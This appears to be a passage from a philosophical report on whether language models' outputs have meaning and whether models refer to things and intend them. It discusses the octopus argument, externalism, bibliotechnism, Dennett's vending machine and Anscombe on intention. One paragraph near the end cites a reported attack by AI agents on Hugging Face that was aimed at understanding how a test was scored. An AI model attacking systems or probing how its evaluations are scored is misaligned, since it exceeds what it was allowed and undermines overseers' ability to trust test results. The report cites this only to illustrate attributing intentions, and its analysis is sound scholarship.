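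## Whether models mean and intend things

The reply on the tenant's screen means that she must give written notice by the end of April, but it doesn't follow that the model meant this, or anything at all. The model might produce meaningful words without meaning anything by them, as a printer does. If the tenant asks the model to email the notice for her, we can also ask whether it intends to end her lease or just produces an email that ends it.

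### What the reply means

If the model's reply means anything, its meaning is presumably derived in Searle's sense, since it comes from the people who use the words. Whether the *word* "means" has a derivative sense when we apply it to the reply is a separate question. "My solicitor's letter and the model's reply both mean that I must write by April" sounds normal. "Those clouds and the French word *pluie* both mean rain" sounds like a joke, because clouds mean rain only by being a sign of it. So the reply can get its meaning from people even though "means" applies to it in the same sense as to the letter.

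We also say that a person means something *by* her words. In "Meaning" (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice tried to explain what sentences mean in terms of what people mean by them. If he was right, "means" has a derivative sense when applied to a sentence, much as "healthy" does when applied to a diet. But that would be true of both the model's reply and the clause, which a solicitor wrote, so it wouldn't show anything special about machines.

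### The octopus

The best-known argument that text alone can't teach a system what words mean comes from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across or get done:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding e means working out i from it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the forms of expressions never encounters the intents, so it can't learn M.

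In their story, A and B are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus, O, taps the undersea cable. He knows no English but is brilliant at finding patterns, and he learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O doesn't know what sticks or bears are, and he can't help.

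Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice because people have written a great deal about bears, whereas O, the octopus in the thought experiment, had overheard only two people. The argument is about systems that learn only to predict text, so it doesn't directly cover models that have also learned from images or people's ratings.

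Bender and Koller also conclude that O's messages don't make sense in themselves, and that A makes sense of them because she assumes someone is trying to tell her something. This doesn't follow from O's ignorance. Suppose he resends an old message of B's, "The spring behind the hill is dry." He doesn't know what it means, but it is still an English sentence about a spring, and A could walk to the spring and find that the sentence is false.

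### Ants, Luke and the history of a name

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask what a word needs to refer to something. In their example, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants' pattern doesn't mean anything, but Luke's message means something false, because Gödel, not Peano, proved this.

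Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that one false sentence about him. His only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Yet he has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, so his beliefs can't be what connects the name to the man. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the connection comes from the history of the name, which people passed on to one another until it reached Luke. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because other speakers can tell them apart. Philosophers call this view externalism.

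A model's training text consists of words with such histories, so its words may refer to Peano or to elms even though it has never met Peano or seen an elm. The question is then whether the model belongs to the community that uses those words. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled this, and they distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen. If he learned to write about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. But Izzy is human, so his case shows only that isolation doesn't prevent reference, and a model might lack something else that he has.

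In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) think that models lack the intentions needed to mean anything. They cite Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. A speaker who picks up a name keeps its reference only if he intends to use it as the person he heard it from did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since small children use names successfully without thinking about speech communities.

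Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue from ambiguity. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else sees what it is and takes her to mean a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, so what she said depends on what she had in mind. They argue that a model has nothing in mind that could settle which meaning applies, because it encodes "bat" the same way for both. They extend this to all words, since any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and someone has to intend one of them.

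Their claim about encoding is true only of the network's input. Later layers combine each word with the words around it, and even Durt accepts that models can tell the two kinds of bat apart in this way. The resulting difference inside the model affects what it goes on to write, though it isn't yet an intention.

Calling the model's reply to the tenant meaningless is also awkward, because a meaningless string can't be false. If the model had told her the deadline was March, she would want to complain that this was wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the string is false on its most natural interpretation, and they accept that people can learn true things from such strings. For the tenant's purposes, a reply that means something then differs little from one she can safely interpret as if it did.

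### Libraries and photocopiers

Words can keep their meaning even when nobody intends anything by producing them. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), imagine that a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare. They use this case to defend what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models, like libraries, are tools for passing on what people have written, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's text can have only "derivative meaning" (derived meaning in this report).

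But models, unlike a photocopier, write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that copies single words at random from a large body of text. If it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would have its meaning but the sentence as a whole would have none, like a sentence formed by wind in sand. A second program replaces the names in an existing sentence. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false, but has meaning because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

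They think that language models preserve something similar. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a new sentence can get both the meanings of its words and what holds them together from the training text. This account fits the tenant's reply well, because the reply can mean what it does without any mind behind it, even though nobody had written about her dates.

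Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody in the training text called him that, the model can't have copied the reference. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing.

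Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names produced by models are some evidence that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretivists understand these. They consider whether the reference could instead come from the people involved, and raise a problem for each option. The model's makers might have intended its words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures that nobody has thought of yet, but another team could have built the same network just to measure how probable sentences are. The user might have intended the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but the same request could have reached the model by chance. If readers supplied the reference, and frogs evolved to make a noise like "rain" on the nights before it rained, their croak would be an English word, since people could learn about the weather from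 it.

The evidence seems weaker in simpler cases. A letting agency's software may fill in a contract with "Flat 12 ('the Premises')". From then on "the Premises" refers to Flat 12, although the software intends nothing. The agency's staff may have intended it, but the wording also helps establish the reference, because the words before the brackets identify the flat and English speakers know that the brackets introduce a name for it. If the model writes "I'll call your flatmate's lease Lease B", the wording might establish what "Lease B" refers to in the same way.

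This explanation is less convincing for "Marion Starlight", a name that comes with only a description. Suppose that most of the facts the model gave were wrong about Robespierre and fitted Danton better. If we would still say that the name referred to Robespierre, then the description can't connect the name to him, as with Luke and Peano, and an intention seems more necessary. One could also deny that the name refers to anyone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that reply.

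### Five positions on models and meaning

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions. He distinguishes how expressions relate to each other (*inferential* semantics) from how they relate to things (*referential* semantics).

| Position | Does a model have inferential semantics? | Does it have referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
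| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Mapping | Yes | Yes, because its concepts are arranged like the things they stand for |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because its words come from people who used them to refer |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only if it has learned from people's feedback |

He places Searle in the first row with Bender and Koller, and Mandelkern and Linzen in the row on communicative chains with Lederman and Mahowald. He suspects people who say "syntax only" mean "inference only", because models can plainly infer that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle, and are too small to have memorised every such inference.

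His case for mapping relies partly on translation. Researchers have lined up the word representations of networks trained on different languages and extracted a bilingual dictionary without giving the program any translations. This works only if the representations are arranged similarly in both languages. The representations of networks trained on text can also line up with those of networks trained on images.

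This bears on whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is *about* the bridge. A defender of mapping would say it is, because the feature has a place in an arrangement that matches the world and that the model uses to produce its answers. Philosophers have long objected that a matching arrangement isn't enough, because one is too easy to find. Søgaard replies that the distances between a network's representations are fixed, so we can't match them with just anything, and that networks whose arrangements match better also perform better.

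Søgaard rejects the "chatbots only" position with a thought experiment. Suppose developers train a model on conversations with people, but it is already so good that none of its weights change. The model is identical before and after this training, yet according to this position it has referential semantics only afterward. If people then copied both versions, some of the identical copies would understand and others wouldn't, which Søgaard finds absurd.

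It is absurd if we are talking about understanding, but much less so if we mean reference. The ants' pattern and Luke's message have the same shape too, and only Luke's refers to Peano. The same distinction weakens one of his objections to communicative chains. Two models learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door". One predicts "door" from "slams", the other from "Benny". Both have the same connection to the person who wrote the sentence, but the first seems to understand the sentence better. That is a good reason to deny that history is enough for understanding, but "door" could still refer to doors in both models' output.

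Søgaard prefers a sixth position, which combines mapping with communicative chains. He thinks mapping is the more natural account for colour words and communicative chains for proper names.

### Dennett's vending machine

Daniel Dennett argued in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) that the meaning of our thoughts is derived. If he is right, a model's words aren't second-rate compared with our thoughts just because their meaning is derived too. Dennett describes an American drinks machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Q means that a quarter has arrived, so it is an error if a metal slug puts the machine into Q. The owners then ship the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, local coins that it can't distinguish from quarters. Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, because people use the machine for a different job, even though nothing inside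 it has changed.

Most people accept that a vending machine's states get their meaning from people's purposes, but think that their own thoughts are different. Dennett asks them to imagine that they want to survive until the twenty-fifth century in a hibernation capsule and build a robot to look after it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans of its own, but its states would still get their meaning from its builder's purposes. Dennett argues that natural selection built us in much the same way, to preserve our genes, so if the robot's meaning is derived, ours is too.

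One answer is that the robot's builder wants something, unlike genes and natural selection. A map can borrow its meaning from the people who drew it because they meant something by it. Natural selection never meant anything, as Dennett agrees, so we can't have borrowed our meaning from it. Selection may explain how we came to have thoughts about coins and bears, but that makes it the cause of their meaning, not something they borrowed it from.

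This answer seems right to me, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to reserve meaning for people. If thoughts can come to mean something through a process that means nothing, training might have the same result in a network, since it too keeps what works and changes what doesn't. The bridge feature might then be about the bridge in its own right, even though the words on the screen get their meaning from us.

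### Meaning what one says

When we ask whether the *model* meant that the deadline was the end of April, we may be looking for a mental act that accompanied the words. In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein argues that we often won't find one even in people. He compares "I shall be delighted to see you" with "The train leaves at 3.30". If someone asks whether you meant the first, you will probably think of what you felt as you said it, but if they ask about the second, you may reply, "Certainly. Why shouldn't I have meant it?" Many different things distinguish meaning what you say from not meaning it, and sometimes they happen before or after you speak.

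The model's reply to the tenant might contain a sentence of each kind. "You must write by the end of April" is like the sentence about the train, and "I'm so glad I could help" is like the one about being delighted. If nothing in the model corresponds to gladness, it didn't mean the second sentence, but it may still have meant the first.

Wittgenstein also considers a man who mentions Napoleon's coronation. Asked whether he meant the man who won at Austerlitz, he says yes, though he need not have thought of Austerlitz at the time. Wittgenstein suggests that in such cases "I meant him" amounts to something like "If you had asked me, I would have said so", which is a hypothesis, even though the past tense suggests an act that took place then. We can't go back and ask a person, but we can copy a conversation with a model up to the moment before its reply, ask which April is in question, and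 repeat this a hundred times. If the answers nearly always agree, we have better evidence of what the model meant, in this sense, than we usually have about each other.

Whether someone means or intends something also depends on the circumstances. A child who puts some chessmen on a board and goes through the motions of taking a king hasn't checkmated anyone, whatever she was thinking, because she wasn't playing a game of chess. If someone asks a player how he knows that he intended to mate his opponent, the player might answer that under these circumstances his move *was* intending to mate him. Similarly, a model that writes "I hereby give notice" might be giving notice in an email to the letting agent but not in a short story, and the difference need not lie in anything that happens inside the model as it writes.

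### Three uses of "intention"

Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein's, begins her book *Intention* (1957) with three uses of the word: we express an intention to do something in the future, we call an action intentional, and we ask with what intention someone did it. Suppose the tenant asks her model, which can search the web and send email, to give notice on her behalf.

A model that can send email might write "I'll email the agent on Monday." Anscombe explains how an expression of intention differs from a prediction by imagining a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the mistake is in what the shopper did, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. So if Monday passes without an email and the model sends it late, it is correcting its action to fit its sentence,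 as the shopper would to fit his list. A chatbot that can't act on Monday could write the same sentence, but nothing it did could count as carrying it out.

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" and expect a reason. Someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. She also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. The model fits this second condition least well. It will give a reason for having sent the email, but the model that described carrying the 1 was wrong about how it had done the addition. The model that sent the email may also know what it did only because the text it reads includes a record of its actions.

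The third use is easier to test. We might say that the model looked up the agent's address in order to send the notice. If so, it should skip the search when the address is in the lease, and try another address when the first email bounces. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses a standard definition of intention as "choice with commitment", on which an agent that intends something has to work out how to achieve it and keeps track of whether it is succeeding. Agents needn't intend every side effect they expect. The model may expect the notice to annoy the landlord, but if it doesn't, the model won't write again to annoy him.

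*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* doubts that chatbots have intentions of this kind. It describes them as trained to make choices that score well, which need not involve committing to a plan. It also warns that philosophers who require an intention to communicate set a very high bar for meaningful language. The doubt is reasonable for a program that only converses, but an agent that writes a plan, follows it and changes it only when something fails behaves more as if it were committed to that plan.

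Researchers have also looked for plans inside the network. Asked for a line that rhymes with "grab it", a model could improvise until the last word, or settle on "rabbit" first and write the line towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts only the second as planning. It requires that the model represent the later word early on and that this representation influence the words in between. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that these two conditions can come apart. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion, researchers could detect information suitable for planning at the line break, but the models didn't rely on it there. So finding something that looks like a plan doesn't show that the model is following it. (An agent's written plan is a different case, because the model reads it back before each step.)

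These distinctions also apply to reports of what AI agents have done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face seemed mainly "motivated" by understanding how a test was scored, not by stealing its answers. This is most naturally read as a claim about the intention with which the agents acted. It could be false in a way that matters, unlike the claim that a lawn is thirsty, because agents that wanted the answers would have searched for different files and stopped at a different point. The claim doesn't require that the agents felt a desire, and someone who prefers Chalmers's vocabulary could call the motive a quasi-desire without changing these predictions.

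### Whether the three words go together

Cappelen and Dever argue that anything that understands questions and answers them must also have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that because models lack intentions, they don't mean anything. Both arguments make it seem that "understand", "mean" and "intend" must either all apply to a system or all fail to apply, but the three are less closely connected than that.

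A text's meaning doesn't depend on whether whatever produced it understands or intends anything, as the accidental photocopies show. What a speaker means *by* a text is more closely tied to what the speaker intends. If the model writes "ask him to confirm" and means the agent rather than the landlord, it must at least be using "him" for the agent, which is hard to separate from intending to refer to the agent. So someone who denies that models have intentions should also deny that they mean anything by their words, but can still accept that the words have a meaning.

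Intending and understanding can also occur separately. A dog that digs under a fence intends to get out but understands no English. It is harder to find a person who understands a language and intends nothing, but a functionalist could accept that a machine understands and intends nothing if it explains the clause whenever someone asks and otherwise pursues no goal. Fenoglio could not accept this, because for him understanding means taking part in a practice of giving reasons. "Means" can also apply to the model's reply in the same sense as it applies to a letter, even if "understands" is derivative when we say it of the model.

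Evidence that a model means, intends or understands something isn't automatically evidence for the other two. A model that tries four addresses until a notice reaches the agent does much of what we expect of something that intends to deliver it. But it may have misunderstood the clause that set the deadline and sent the notice a month late.
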